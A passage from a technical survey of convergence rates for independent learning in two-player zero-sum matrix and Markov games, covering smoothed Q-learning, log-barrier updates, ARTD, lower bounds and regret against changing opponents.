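For Markov games, the first term is of order 1/√K, up to logarithms, and the bias is a multiple of τ log m/(1 − γ)². Reducing the gap to ε plus the bias therefore takes on the order of 1/ε rounds in a matrix game and 1/ε² in a Markov game.

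The matrix-game rate is surprisingly good for players who see only their own rewards. In the wider class of smooth, strongly monotone games, payoff-based methods can't generally beat 1/√K. Chen and colleagues explain that a player's payoff in a matrix game is linear in each policy, so an average of rewards directly estimates the direction of improvement. They attribute the slower Markov rate to stage games that aren't exactly zero-sum. That can't be the whole explanation, at least within this proof, because √E would also enter the value error W directly even if d were zero.

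Both rates describe convergence to the softmax fixed point, not to a Nash equilibrium. In the matrix game with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), this fixed point still has a Nash gap of 0.045 at temperature 0.1. A player who needs a smaller gap has to lower the temperature, which changes the constant in front of 1/K.

The later paper gives explicit conditions for matrix games. The ratio β/α must be at most the smaller of τℓ³/32 and ℓτ³/(128m²), where ℓ = 1/(1 + (m − 1) exp(2/τ)) is the lowest probability. With two actions per player, the proof gives the following numbers.

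| Temperature | Lowest probability ℓ | Largest permitted β/α | Rounds that suffice for a regularised gap of 0.1 | Limit on the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻²⁹ | 6 × 10⁶¹ | 0.14 |

In each row, the number of rounds grows as 1/ε, up to a logarithm, but the rows start from vastly different values. If we allow half the gap for the bias, guaranteeing a true Nash gap of 0.1 requires a temperature of 0.036. At that temperature, the same formula gives about 10¹⁵⁵ rounds.

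The problem is worse in Markov games, because the exponent in ℓ becomes 2/((1 − γ)τ). With a discount factor of 0.9, a temperature of 1 gives the same floor as a temperature of 0.1 in a matrix game. The 2023 paper has the same exponential dependence, partly hidden in constants labelled with a τ, and its mixing time adds more. The paper notes the bias and suggests decreasing the temperature over time as future work.

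### Removing the bias costs an eighth power

The later paper attributes the exponential sample count to a lack of exploration and makes a small change to the update. The policy now moves towards a mixture of the softmax response, with weight 1 − τ, and uniform play, with weight τ. With m actions, this keeps every probability at or above τ/m. At temperature 0.1 with two actions, the minimum probability rises from 2 × 10⁻⁹ to 0.05.

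Leaving out the action counts, the Nash gap in a matrix game is now at most of the order of

τ + √α / τ^(3/2) + β / (ατ²),

plus a smaller term in α and a term that disappears once K is somewhat larger than 1/β. The first part is the bias from smoothing and exploration, the second is noise in the action estimates, and the third arises because the estimates lag behind the moving policies. To bring each part down to ε:

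1. The temperature τ must be of order ε.
2. The fast step α must be of order ε²τ³, which is ε⁵.
3. The policy step β must be of order εατ², which is ε⁸.

The number of rounds is therefore of order ε⁻⁸, up to logarithms. The Markov version has the same exponent, since the outer loop adds only a logarithmic factor. Zhang restates this as a Nash gap of order t^(−1/8) after t rounds, so halving the gap takes 256 times as many rounds.

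The ratio β/α is now of order ε³, so the gap between the two speeds widens as ε shrinks. This is because the proof bounds the policies' movement by a constant when it analyses the estimates, similar to the crude approach that the 2023 paper avoided. That paper's careful decoupling gives the fast rate only up to a bias, and the proof of convergence to a true equilibrium loses the fast rate.

For two actions and a gap of 0.1, the paper's explicit settings require about 9 × 10²⁹ rounds. That is far fewer than 10¹⁵⁵ but still far too many for any real use. The authors say that their bounds are unlikely to be the best possible, and later log-barrier methods reach t^(−1/4). The t^(−1/8) guarantee covers only the expected gap of the final policies, averaged over a fixed distribution of starting states, and not the policies the players use along the way. It also requires the players to choose their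 step sizes and loop length to suit the target gap.

The added exploration may not be necessary. Chen and colleagues conclude that the original rule's sample complexity isn't polynomial in 1/ε, but their calculation is an upper bound, so it shows only that this proof doesn't yield a polynomial. Faizal, Ozdaglar and Wainwright (2024), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Polymatrix Games*, obtain a polynomial bound for smoothed best responses in zero-sum matrix games without added exploration. According to Chen and colleagues, its exponent is 8 + ν for some ν > 0. Players who can see each other's policies need only about 1/ε² rounds in the same analysis.

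Faizal and colleagues study a slightly different rule, which updates the action estimates with unbiased samples of the underlying payoffs and uses two timescales. Their result still shows that softmax responses alone don't make a learner take exponential time. In Markov games, Chen and colleagues' polynomial bound for the two-loop rule relies on the added exploration, and Ouhamma and Kamgarpour's relies on replacing softmax.

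### When there are too many states for a table

All of these rules store a separate number for each state and action, which is impractical in a game with billions of states. The usual remedy is function approximation, in which the player computes its estimates from a formula with a manageable number of adjustable weights. In the linear case, the estimate for state s and action a is Σ wⱼ φⱼ(s, a), where the features φⱼ are fixed in advance and the player learns only the weights wⱼ.

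Q-learning with linear estimates can diverge even for a single learner, because it combines approximation with targets built from its own estimates and with samples from a policy other than the one it evaluates. *Two-Timescale Q-Learning with Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adapts the two-loop scheme to prevent divergence. It holds one copy of the weights fixed during each inner loop and uses that copy to compute the targets, as in the deep Q-network, a well-known method that uses neural networks.

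The stored policy also has to go, since it needs an entry for every state. The players average weights instead. Fast weights w follow the samples, with a projection that keeps them bounded, and slow weights θ follow the fast ones:

θ ← (1 − β) θ + β w.

Each player then plays the softmax response to the averaged estimates that θ produces, whereas under doubly smoothed dynamics a player plays an average of softmax responses.

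The regularised Nash gap can't measure progress directly, because it is defined for policies and θ is a list of weights. Chen and colleagues show that, after a change of variables, the slow estimates move much as policies do in smoothed best-response dynamics. The change of variables requires each state's payoff matrix to be invertible, but many aren't. Their Lyapunov function avoids this requirement. It is the minimum, over all policy pairs, of the regularised gap plus a squared measure of how poorly the pair fits the current estimates.

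With linear features and under further assumptions, they obtain a last-iterate bound that implies a polynomial number of samples for finding a Nash equilibrium. The variant of the two-state game shows that such a result cannot hold for arbitrary features. Suppose the features let each player learn the difference between its two actions in each state, but force the same average level on both states. When both players mix evenly, the game is in each state half the time, and the best fit gives both A and B a value of 1 for player 1, instead of 0.5 and 1.5. Player 1 then sees no advantage in moving to B. The stage game in A looks like plain matching pennies, so the players' estimates give them no reason to stop mixing evenly.

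But player 1 could raise its value in A from 0.5 to 0.8 by always choosing action 2 there, which moves the game to B. A Nash gap of 0.3 therefore remains however many samples the players collect. More generally, if the features leave a permanent error in the action estimates, √E never falls below that error, and by the mismatch inequality the players' values may also disagree by up to 2/(1 − γ) times that amount. With imperfect features, one can expect at most an approximate equilibrium whose quality depends on the features.

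Other work on independent learners with function approximation has studied episodic games and proved bounds on regret, the reward lost during learning. Such bounds don't guarantee that the final policies are good. In their later paper on tabular methods, Chen and colleagues still list function approximation as a direction for future work and call it necessary for large-scale applications.

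## How fast can the policies actually played approach equilibrium?

The t^(−1/8) bound of Chen and colleagues applies to the policies at the end of a run whose length the players choose beforehand. Players whose rewards count from the start need a bound that holds in every round. A faster rate is easy to get for average policies. *The Harder Path* notes that players in a matrix game who see only their own rewards can reduce the Nash gap of these averages to the order of t^(−1/2).

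### Why averages converge while play cycles

A player's regret is the extra payoff it could have earned so far by using the best single policy in every round. Let r(x, y) be player 1's expected payoff in a matrix game when the players use policies x and y, and let xₖ and yₖ be their policies in round k. After t rounds the two regrets are

R₁ = max Σ r(x, yₖ) − Σ r(xₖ, yₖ) and R₂ = Σ r(xₖ, yₖ) − min Σ r(xₖ, y),

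with the maximum over x and the minimum over y. When we add them, the payoffs that the players actually received cancel. Since r is linear in each policy, what remains is t times the Nash gap of the two average policies. The averages therefore have a gap of exactly (R₁ + R₂)/t, an identity that Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, extend to some games with more than two players. If both regrets grow like √t, the gap of the averages shrinks like t^(−1/2).

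This identity does not limit the gap in any single round. In the four-switch cycle in matching pennies, each player wins half the rounds and would also have won half by playing either action every time. Both regrets are therefore zero after every full cycle, but the policies played have a gap of 2 in every round.

Taking small steps doesn't cure the cycling. Suppose the players choose action 1 with probabilities 1/2 + u and 1/2 + w, and each moves its probability in the direction that raises its own payoff:

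u ← u + s w, w ← w − s u,

where s is the step size with the constants absorbed. Each step multiplies u² + w² by 1 + s². With s = 0.1, the distance from equilibrium grows by about 0.5% per step, so the players spiral outwards until they reach the edge.

An optimistic step counts the latest information twice and subtracts the information before it, which amounts to guessing where the opponent is heading:

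u ← u + s (2w − previous w), w ← w − s (2u − previous u).

With s = 0.1 again, the distance now shrinks by about 0.5% per step after the first few.

### From optimistic steps to a single run of play

In 2021, Wei and colleagues used optimistic gradient steps to obtain the first finite-time guarantee of this kind for Markov games. An optimistic step requires fairly accurate payoffs, but a payoff-based player has only noisy samples. The players in their method therefore hold their policies fixed for a batch of rounds, estimate the payoffs, and then update together at every state. To choose the batch length, they need to know a bound on the uniform hitting time L. The resulting guarantee concerns distances between policies, and Zhang converts it into a Nash gap of order t^(−1/8) for the final policies.

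*Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2023) removed the need for both the batches and knowledge of L. In its rule for matrix games, the player estimates the loss of the action it played as the observed loss divided by p + b, where p is the action's probability and b is a small number that keeps the estimate from growing too large. The player also adds τ times the logarithm of each action's probability to that action's loss, where τ is a temperature, and this pulls the policy towards equal probabilities. In round t, τ is t^(−1/8), b is t^(−3/8) and the policy step η is t^(−5/8).

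These exponents balance several errors. At any fixed temperature, the pull towards even mixing gives the game a single regularised equilibrium, and the players' squared distance from it shrinks by a fraction ητ per round. The bias from b, the sampling noise, and the movement of the regularised equilibrium as the temperature falls all counteract this shrinkage, and each holds the squared distance at about t^(−1/4). The distance is therefore of order t^(−1/8), the same as the error from the temperature.

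In a Markov game, the regularised equilibrium at a state also moves whenever the value estimates change. If the payoffs change by δ, it can move by as much as δ/τ, because it is sensitive to payoffs when the regularisation towards even mixing is weak. Accounting for this extra movement changes the eighths in the exponents to ninths, which would give a rate of t^(−1/9). The theorem gives the slightly slower rate t^(−1/(9 + ν)) for any ν > 0, and with high probability the bound holds in all rounds at once.

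Choosing a small ν greatly increases one factor in the bound, L/(1 − γ) to the power 2 + 1/ν. In the two-state game, L/(1 − γ) is 8, so reducing ν from 1 to 0.1 raises this factor from 512 to about 69 billion, while improving the rate from t^(−1/10) to t^(−1/9.1).

The same paper has a rule for Markov games in which L may be infinite. Its guarantee, which Cai and colleagues call path convergence, covers only the states that the players actually visit. The gap of their policies in those states is measured as if both players would play optimally from the next round on, and its average is of order t^(−1/10). Path convergence is a much weaker property, since in the variant of the two-state game where player 1 can stay in A forever, the players could satisfy it without ever learning how to play in B.

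### Playing the average

Since averages converge so easily, one might simply play them. The 2025 reduction by Cai and colleagues does this. Each player updates a hidden policy by an ordinary low-regret rule and plays the average of its hidden policies so far. The difficulty is that the low-regret rule needs to know how each action would do against the opponent's hidden policy, which the opponent never plays. Linearity solves this. If gₜ(a) is the expected payoff of action a against the average that the opponent plays in round t, its payoff against the hidden policy added in that round is

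t gₜ(a) − (t − 1) gₜ₋₁(a).

If each player receives its exact expected payoff for every action after each round, the policies in play have a gap of order (log d)/t in a matrix game with d actions per player. With only sampled rewards, the subtraction magnifies the noise. At round 100, errors of 0.01 in the two averages can produce an error of nearly 2 in the difference. The version for players who see only their own rewards therefore estimates the payoffs, and it converges at a rate of t^(−1/5).

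The reduction doesn't apply directly to Markov games, where a player's total reward isn't linear in its policy, as Leslie and colleagues' coin-tossing example showed.

### The t^(−1/4) barrier

*The Harder Path* shows that when players can't see each other's actions, last-iterate convergence must be slower than convergence of the average policies, even in matrix games with two actions per player. Its lower bound uses games in which player 1 loses either one unit or nothing each round. The table gives the chance of a loss, where e is a small positive or negative number that player 1 doesn't know.

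| | Player 2 plays action 1 | Player 2 plays action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays action 1 | 2/3 − e | 1/3 + e |
| Player 1 plays action 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Player 2's equilibrium policy is to mix evenly, whatever e is. Player 1 should use action 1 with probability 1/(2 − 6e), which is 0.59 if e = 0.05 and 0.43 if e = −0.05. To play well, player 1 has to find out which game it is in, but its results contain less information about e as player 2 gets closer to even mixing. When player 2 mixes evenly, both of player 1's actions lose exactly half the time in either game, so player 1's results contain no information about e.

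Suppose player 2 deviates slightly and plays action 1 with probability 1/2 + δ. The chance that player 1's first action loses then differs by 4δe between the games e and −e. With δ and e both 0.05, player 1 must tell a 51.2% chance of losing from a 52.2% chance, which takes about 10,000 rounds. In general, telling the two games apart takes about 1/(δe)² rounds. If the gap must never exceed f, then δ can be at most of order f, and player 1 must detect an e of order f. That requires about 1/f⁴ rounds, so f can't shrink faster than t^(−1/4).

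The exact exponent depends on how one treats rare bad rounds. The theorem measures the gap by the p-th root of the expected value of gapᵖ. With p = 1 this is the ordinary expected gap, and with p = 2 it is the root mean square, which gives large gaps more weight. For any p above 0 and up to 2, no learning rule can keep this measure below

(4^(−1/p)/118) × t^(−1/(2 + p))

in all of these games, even if it only has to do so eventually. That is t^(−1/3)/472 for the expected gap and t^(−1/4)/236 for the root mean square. Values of p above 2 can't give a faster rate than t^(−1/4) either.

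The exponent changes because player 2 can concentrate its deviations. If player 2 deviates by a large amount in a fraction fᵖ of the rounds and plays perfectly otherwise, the measure is still of order f. Each large deviation reveals much more about e than a small one, and player 1 then needs about 1/f^(2 + p) rounds in total.

One of the paper's own methods exploits this. The players occasionally explore and otherwise play their current best estimates. For the root mean square, they explore in about one round in a thousand by round one million. The method reaches the optimal rate up to logarithms for each p up to 2, but the players need a shared random number so that they explore in the same rounds. Because they never stop exploring, they may play badly in infinitely many rounds. A second method avoids the exploration rounds but reaches the optimal rate only near a final round that the players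 fix in advance.

### Log-barrier updates

Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*, removed both drawbacks. Their rule is easiest to write in terms of the reciprocals of the action probabilities. After a round in which the player incurs a loss between 0 and 1, each action a gets a new probability p′(a):

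1/p′(a) = [ 1 − ητ + η × (loss, if a was the action played) ] / p(a) + λ,

where η is the step size, τ is the temperature, and λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula comes from penalising a policy by −Σ log p(a), the log barrier, which goes to infinity as any probability approaches zero. Its temperature term shrinks all the reciprocals by the same percentage, and λ then adds the same amount to each, so rare actions gain probability at the expense of common ones.

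The main advantage is that a single sample can change a probability only by a small percentage, however rare the action is. Suppose an action has probability 0.001, the step is 0.1 and the loss is 1. Ignoring the small corrections, the reciprocal of the probability rises from 1,000 to 1,100, so the probability falls to about 0.0009. The usual exponential update with the same unbiased loss estimate would multiply the action's weight by e^(−100).

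With η of order t^(−3/4) and τ of order t^(−1/4), up to a logarithm, the gap is at most of order t^(−1/4) in all rounds at once, with high probability. A rough calculation explains the exponents. Each round shrinks the squared error of the policies by a fraction of order ητ, while noise adds about η², so the squared error settles near η/τ. For the error to be no larger than τ, η can be at most of order τ³. The policies also have to keep up as the temperature τ falls, so ητ must be at least of order 1/t. Together these conditions require τ⁴ to be at least of order 1/t, so τ must be at least of order t^(−1/4).

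Earlier proofs tracked the distance to the regularised equilibrium, but that equilibrium moves as the temperature falls. Fiegel and colleagues instead track how strongly the regularised payoffs still push the current policy to change. This quantity is zero at the regularised equilibrium, and one can bound it without knowing where that equilibrium is.

The optimal exponent comes with large constants. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, September 2026), which studies a related problem, derives from the proof that the bound scales as d²t^(−1/4), where d is the number of actions per player and t is the number of rounds. Reaching a gap of ε then takes about d⁸/ε⁴ rounds, compared with d/ε⁵ for the 2025 reduction. With ten actions per player, and ignoring other constants, the reduction has the better guarantee for any gap above 10⁻⁷.

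### ARTD, step by step

In October 2026, Zhang used Adaptive Regularized TD Learning (ARTD) to obtain the t^(−1/4) rate for Markov games with a finite L. Temporal difference (TD) learning is the general name for learning from a reward plus the estimated value of the next state.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and ARTD multiplies values by 1 − γ to keep them in the same range. For each state s, a player stores a policy p(s), a value estimate w(s) and a running average z(s). The policies start uniform, and w and z start at 1/2. One temperature τ applies to the whole game and starts at 512(1 − γ).

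Play is divided into covers, each of which ends once the players have observed at least one reward and next state from every state. In the two-state game, this takes about three rounds when both players mix evenly. The value estimates and the temperature change only between covers. Otherwise, changes at other states could keep altering the stage game at a rarely visited state before the players adapted to it.

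At the start of a cover, the player computes

q = 1 − γ + γ × (largest w − smallest w) + τ, θ = τ/q, ε = min(1, (m + n)θ),

where m and n are the two players' numbers of actions. The number q is an upper limit on the size of the learning signals, and θ is the temperature relative to that limit. They determine a probability floor h and three step sizes:

h = cε/(m + n), κ = cε², α = cθκ, β = cθα.

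Here c is a small constant, the same for all games, whose value Zhang doesn't specify. In each round of the cover, a player in state s does the following:

1. It draws an action from p(s), receives its reward and observes the next state s′.
2. It computes the normalised target Y = (1 − γ) r + γ w(s′), where r is player 1's reward, and the signal (Y − w(s))/q.
3. It changes p(s) by a log-barrier update with step α and relative temperature θ. Player 1 treats the signal as a gain and player 2 treats it as a loss. No probability may fall below h.
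4. It moves the running average: z(s) ← (1 − κ) z(s) + κY.

When the cover ends, the player makes two further changes:

1. It moves each value estimate w(s) by β times the difference z(s) − w(s), after clipping that difference to between −τ and τ.
2. It lowers the temperature by the fraction

β / [ 2 (1/(1 − γ) + √(m + n)) ] × τ / max(τ, D),

where D is the largest difference between z and the old w at any state.

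In Cai and colleagues' 2023 method, a single value estimate both averages out the noise and defines the stage game. It can't change fast enough to do the first and slowly enough to do the second. ARTD separates these roles. Its running average, z, averages the samples quickly, while w defines the stage game and moves in small, clipped steps of at most βτ.

The adaptive temperature keeps the policies from changing faster than the value estimates can keep up. If the error in some value estimate, as measured by z, is ten times the temperature, the temperature falls at a tenth of its normal speed.

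In the two-state game, for example, adding 1 to the rewards and dividing by 3 rescales them to between 0 and 1, and the equilibrium values become 0.417 for A and 0.583 for B. If the players have found these values, still mix evenly, and have reached a temperature of 0.01, then q is 0.593, θ is 0.017 and ε is 0.067. If they then match in A and stay there, the target is ½ × ⅔ + ½ × 0.417 = 0.542, which is 0.125 above the current value. Even if c were 1, player 1 would raise the probability of its action by only about four millionths. A value estimate could move by at most 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ per cover.

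### Where the rate comes from

For any policies and value estimates, Zhang shows that the Nash gap is at most

2 / (1 − γ)² × (Δ + ρ),

where Δ is the largest Nash gap in any stage game defined by w, and ρ is the largest change that Shapley's operator would make to w. It is therefore enough for the players to play each stage game well and for the values to be nearly consistent with one another. The proof shows that, with high probability, both errors stay within the order of (m + n)τ, up to logarithms.

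The speeds follow from this target. A running average with step κ has noise of order √κ, so κ must be of order τ² to keep the noise no larger than τ. The policies must change more slowly than the average that tracks them by a factor of τ, so α is of order τ³. The values must change more slowly than the policies by another factor of τ, so β is of order τ⁴. Since the temperature falls by a fraction of order β per cover, it takes about 1/τ⁴ covers to reach a temperature of τ. A cover lasts at most on the order of L + 1 rounds, up to logarithmic factors. After t rounds, both τ and the Nash gap are therefore of order t^(−1/4).

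Zhang avoids the loss that reduced the convergence rate's exponent from 1/8 to 1/9 by comparing the players' policies with a hypothetical reference policy. This policy starts uniform and takes one log-barrier step, using exact payoffs, at each visit to a state. Its step size limits how far it can move, however sensitive the regularised equilibrium is to changes in the values.

The lower bound from *The Harder Path* also applies here, because matrix games are a special case of Markov games. ARTD doesn't use a confidence level, and its guarantee holds at every level, weakening only by a logarithmic factor. The guarantee therefore implies the same t^(−1/4) rate for the root-mean-square gap, up to logarithms. The lower bound shows that no rule with the same information can have a better exponent by that measure. For the expected gap, it doesn't rule out a t^(−1/3) rate. It also doesn't determine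 how the gap must depend on L, the discount factor or the number of actions.

### How many rounds is that?

The table compares the guarantees for Markov games, ignoring everything except the exponent.

| Method | What the guarantee covers | Nash gap after t rounds | Rounds for a gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues (2021) | Final policies, with high probability | t^(−1/8) | 10⁸ |
| Chen and colleagues (2024) | Final policies, expected gap | t^(−1/8) | 10⁸ |
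| Cai and colleagues (2023) | Every round, with high probability | t^(−1/(9 + ν)) | Just over 10⁹ |
| Zhang's ARTD | Every round, with high probability | t^(−1/4) | 10⁴ |

Ten thousand rounds sounds practical, but the omitted factors matter. ARTD's bound is

(m + n)(L + 1)^(1/4) / [ (1 − γ)^(9/4) (t + 1)^(1/4) ],

times logarithms and a constant. The two-state game has m + n = 4, L = 4 and γ = 1/2, so a gap of 0.1 takes

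4⁴ × 5 × 2⁹ × 10⁴ ≈ 6.5 billion rounds.

A sharper version of the bound in Zhang's appendix halves this. The gap of 0.1 is measured in rescaled rewards, so it corresponds to 0.3 in the original game, and reaching a gap of 0.1 there would take 81 times as long. The logarithms have a larger effect, raising the 6.5 billion to about 3 × 10¹⁶ at 90% confidence, not including the unspecified constant.

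This is still an enormous improvement on Cai and colleagues' 2023 bound, for which the same calculation gives about 10³⁹ rounds with the best choice of ν, before constants and logarithms. These figures are upper bounds from proofs, so ARTD might learn a game this small far sooner, but Zhang's paper contains no experiments that test this.

### What the players must share

Zhang's players exchange no messages, don't see each other's actions and don't need to know L. But both know the set of states and how many actions each player has. Player 2 must also know that the payoffs are exactly opposite, because it reverses the sign of its own payoff to recover r.

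Both players start from the same w, z and τ and use the same c. They then see the same states and recover the same rewards, so their covers end in the same round and their value estimates are identical. This neatly avoids the mismatch that took so much work in the proofs for decentralized Q-learning and for Chen and colleagues' rule, but it makes the players less independent than they look. They are in effect running one shared value learner on public data, with two private policies. If each player's reward carried its own noise, their value estimates would drift apart and the proof as written would no longer apply.

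### What seeing the opponent's actions buys

The lower bound depends on player 1 not knowing player 2's actions. If player 1 can see them, it can estimate each entry of the table separately, and so can learn e even when player 2 mixes evenly. When both players mix evenly, each entry gets a quarter of the samples, and the error in the estimate of e shrinks like t^(−1/2).

*Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that players can reach this rate in every matrix game, although it is harder than the example suggests. A natural approach, playing the best policies for the estimated table with some uniform exploration mixed in, gives only t^(−1/4) again, because sampling an entry that neither player favours requires both to explore at once. If each explores in a fraction x of the rounds, such an entry gets only about x²t samples, so its error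 is about 1/(x√t). Exploration itself adds a loss of about x per round, and the two balance when x is about t^(−1/4).

The players also cannot drop actions that look bad. In one of Hait and colleagues' examples, player 1's losses are as follows, for some small unknown e > 0.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays action 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Player 1 plays action 2 | 1 | 0 | −e |
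| Player 1 plays action 3 | 0 | e | 0 |

When both players choose action 3, the gap is 2e. To learn e, they must sample the pairs (2, 3) and (3, 2), each of which has a gap of 1 + e. A single player, by contrast, can learn how good an action is just by trying it.

Hait and colleagues' method divides play into epochs, each twice as long as the last. At the start of each epoch, the players estimate the payoff table using data from the previous epoch and add a log barrier for each player. They then play the equilibrium of that regularised game until the epoch ends, so they change their policies only about log t times in t rounds.

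The log barrier again limits the effect of estimation errors for rare actions. At the regularised equilibrium, the estimated payoff of an action with probability x must fall below the current policy's by a margin that grows like 1/x as x shrinks. The error in that estimate grows only like 1/√x, so even a poorly estimated rare action can't be much better than the current policy. This argument requires the probabilities from one epoch to remain relevant in the next, and most of the proof shows that no probability rises by more than a factor of 16d between epochs.

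The resulting gap is of order d²/√t. Zhang's September 2026 paper improves this to √(d/t), which is optimal in both d and t up to logarithmic factors. If all of player 2's actions have the same effect, player 1 has to find the best of d actions from noisy samples, and no method can do that at a faster rate in general.

In Zhang's method, the players again play an average of hidden policies. Both players see both actions and the common payoff, so each can compute both players' hidden and actual policies. Each can then reweight samples from the actual policies to estimate payoffs against the hidden ones. The reweighting is noisy when a hidden policy favours an action that the actual policy rarely uses, so in such rounds both players give their hidden policies less weight in the average. Each phase of learning at least halves the guaranteed gap. The average in each phase starts with a large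 weight on the previous phase's result, so the players don't play badly while they search for better policies.

The next table compares these results with those for players who see less or more. The last column uses ten actions per player and a gap of 0.1, and omits constants and logarithms.

| What a player observes | Method | Nash gap after t rounds | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own rewards | Cai and colleagues (2023) | √d × t^(−1/8) | 10¹² |
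| Own rewards | Cai and colleagues (2025) | (d/t)^(1/5) | 10⁶ |
| Own rewards | Fiegel and colleagues | d² × t^(−1/4) | 10¹² |
| Own rewards | Zhang's ARTD, with one state | 2d × t^(−1/4) | 1.6 × 10⁹ |
| Rewards and the opponent's actions | Hait and colleagues | d² × t^(−1/2) | 10⁶ |
| Rewards and the opponent's actions | Zhang, September 2026 | √(d/t) | 10³ |
| Exact payoffs of all actions | Cai and colleagues (2025) | (log d)/t | 23 |

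Hait and colleagues also ran their method for ten million rounds on two simulated security games, one with 61 by 21 actions and the other with 39 by 35. Their method had a smaller gap than the naive exploration method and four methods that ignore the opponent's actions, including the 2025 reduction and the log-barrier rule of Fiegel and colleagues. For most of the methods, the gap fell at about the rate theory predicts.

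## What if the opponent follows another rule, or the game is not zero-sum?

The convergence theorems for decentralized Q-learning and ARTD assume that both players follow the same rule and that one player's gain is the other's loss. A player that sees only its own rewards cannot directly check either assumption, and it controls only its own rule.

### An opponent who settles down

If player 2's policy converges, player 1 faces an ordinary Markov decision process in the long run, which a rational rule should learn to solve. Sayin and colleagues prove that decentralized Q-learning does so, under the same conditions on step sizes, temperature and routes between states as in their convergence theorem. Player 1's value estimates approach those of a best response, and its weighted average policy approaches a best response. With a temperature floor τ, two actions and a discount factor of 1/2, the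 remaining errors are at most about 7τ in the values and 39τ in the payoff. Both bounds are half of those for two learners, because only one player smooths its responses.

The result also requires player 2's limiting policy to give every action a positive probability, so it doesn't cover an opponent who always plays action 1, the easiest kind to exploit. The requirement makes sense in games where some states can be reached only through certain actions, because an opponent who stops playing one of those actions may make a state unreachable. In the two-state game, both states can be reached whichever actions the players choose, so the requirement is probably unnecessary there.

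The guarantee covers average policies, but the player's current policies should also be good against an opponent whose policy has settled. If every action estimate is within e of its true value, a softmax player with m actions loses at most 2e + τ log m per decision. In self-play, a small error at a low temperature could make a policy easy to exploit, but an opponent whose policy has settled doesn't adapt to exploit it.

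Zhang proves rationality for the policies that ARTD actually plays. Player 2's limiting policy may now give some actions zero probability, but the uniform hitting time L must be finite. The proof tracks τ/p(a) for each action a, where τ is the temperature and p(a) is the action's probability. Under the log-barrier updates, the difference between two actions' values of τ/p(a) settles near a multiple of the difference between their expected payoffs. If the multiple is 1 and one of two actions is worse by 0.1 in rescaled rewards, the worse action's probability is about 0.09 at temperature 0.01 and 0.01 at temperature 0.001. The temperature tends to zero against any opponent, so player 1 eventually almost always picks a best action.

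Neither result gives a rate, and none is possible without knowing how fast the opponent settles.

### The same rule at another speed

Two players might use the same rule with different step sizes. In matching pennies, suppose that both use individual Q-learning but that player 2's estimates move c times as fast as player 1's. As before, u and w are the differences between each player's two estimates. They now follow

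u′ = 2 tanh(w/2τ) − u,

w′ = c [ −2 tanh(u/2τ) − w ].

The chase terms no longer cancel in the earlier Lyapunov function, but they do if we divide player 2's part by c. The quantity

log cosh(u/2τ) + (1/c) log cosh(w/2τ)

falls at the rate [ u tanh(u/2τ) + w tanh(w/2τ) ] / 2τ, exactly as it did at equal speeds. The players therefore still converge, whatever c is.

In a Markov game, the players' value estimates may not sum to zero during learning, so the chase terms don't fully cancel, and unequal speeds make the remainder larger. A small discount factor can compensate, because it limits how much the value estimates affect the stage games. *On the Heterogeneity of Independent Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2021) proves that two-timescale fictitious play converges if the discount factor is below the product of two ratios, one between the players' belief steps and one between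 their value steps. If one player's steps are both 80% of the other's, the product is 0.64, so the theorem covers a discount factor of 0.5 but not 0.9. At equal speeds the product is 1, so the theorem covers every discount factor below 1.

Fictitious play requires seeing the opponent's actions. *Convergence of Heterogeneous Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2023) extends the analysis to two families of rules that include payoff-based ones, in which a player sees only its own rewards. The two players can differ in whether they see each other's actions and whether they know the model. Any mixture of these rules converges to an equilibrium, or near one if the players keep experimenting. If the players use different step sizes, convergence again requires a sufficiently small discount factor.

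These conditions are sufficient for convergence, but players may well converge without them. The 2023 paper leaves actor-critic and gradient-based rules, as well as rates of convergence, to future work. Its theorem therefore doesn't cover a decentralized Q-learner playing against an actor-dual-critic player, even though each rule converges when both players use it.

### An opponent who never settles

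An opponent may also keep changing its policy forever, perhaps because it knows the learner's rule and wants to exploit it. The usual guarantee in this case is a bound on regret, mostly studied in episodic games. Play lasts K episodes of H rounds each, and the opponent can choose any policy at the start of each episode. The learner sees the states and its own payoffs.

A learner's regret depends on the benchmark. Suppose that in matching pennies, player 2 chooses action 1 with probability 0.6 in half of the episodes and 0.9 in the other half. Always playing action 1 would have earned player 1 an average of 0.5 per episode. Strong regret compares the learner's reward with the reward of this policy, the best fixed one in hindsight, while weak regret compares it with the value of the game, which is 0 here. Weak regret is never larger than strong regret, because an equilibrium policy is one of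 the fixed policies and earns at least the value against any opponent.

*Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proves that low strong regret can require exponentially many episodes. The proof uses a game that works like a combination lock. A secret string of H bits stays the same in every episode, and the learner earns the high reward at the end only if it makes the right choice in every round. The game is always in state 0 or state 1. One of these states means the learner has made no mistake so far, but the opponent redraws at random which one it is. In state 0 the right action is the secret bit for that round, and in state 1 it is the opposite bit. Whatever the learner does, the sequence of states looks like coin tosses to it, so it can learn about the secret only from the final reward.

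The learner has to search through 2ᴴ combinations in a game with H rounds, or about a million when H = 20. Over K episodes, its strong regret is at least of the order of √(2ᴴK) or K, whichever is smaller. With 20 rounds, it therefore loses a constant amount per episode for roughly the first million episodes, compared with a fixed policy that uses the secret bits. The game has at most two states per round, two actions for the learner and four for the opponent.

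This obstacle is statistical. The learner lacks information, so more computing power would not help. A learner that sees the opponent's actions can achieve low strong regret in principle, but Tian and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Bai, Jin and Yu that doing so is still computationally hard.

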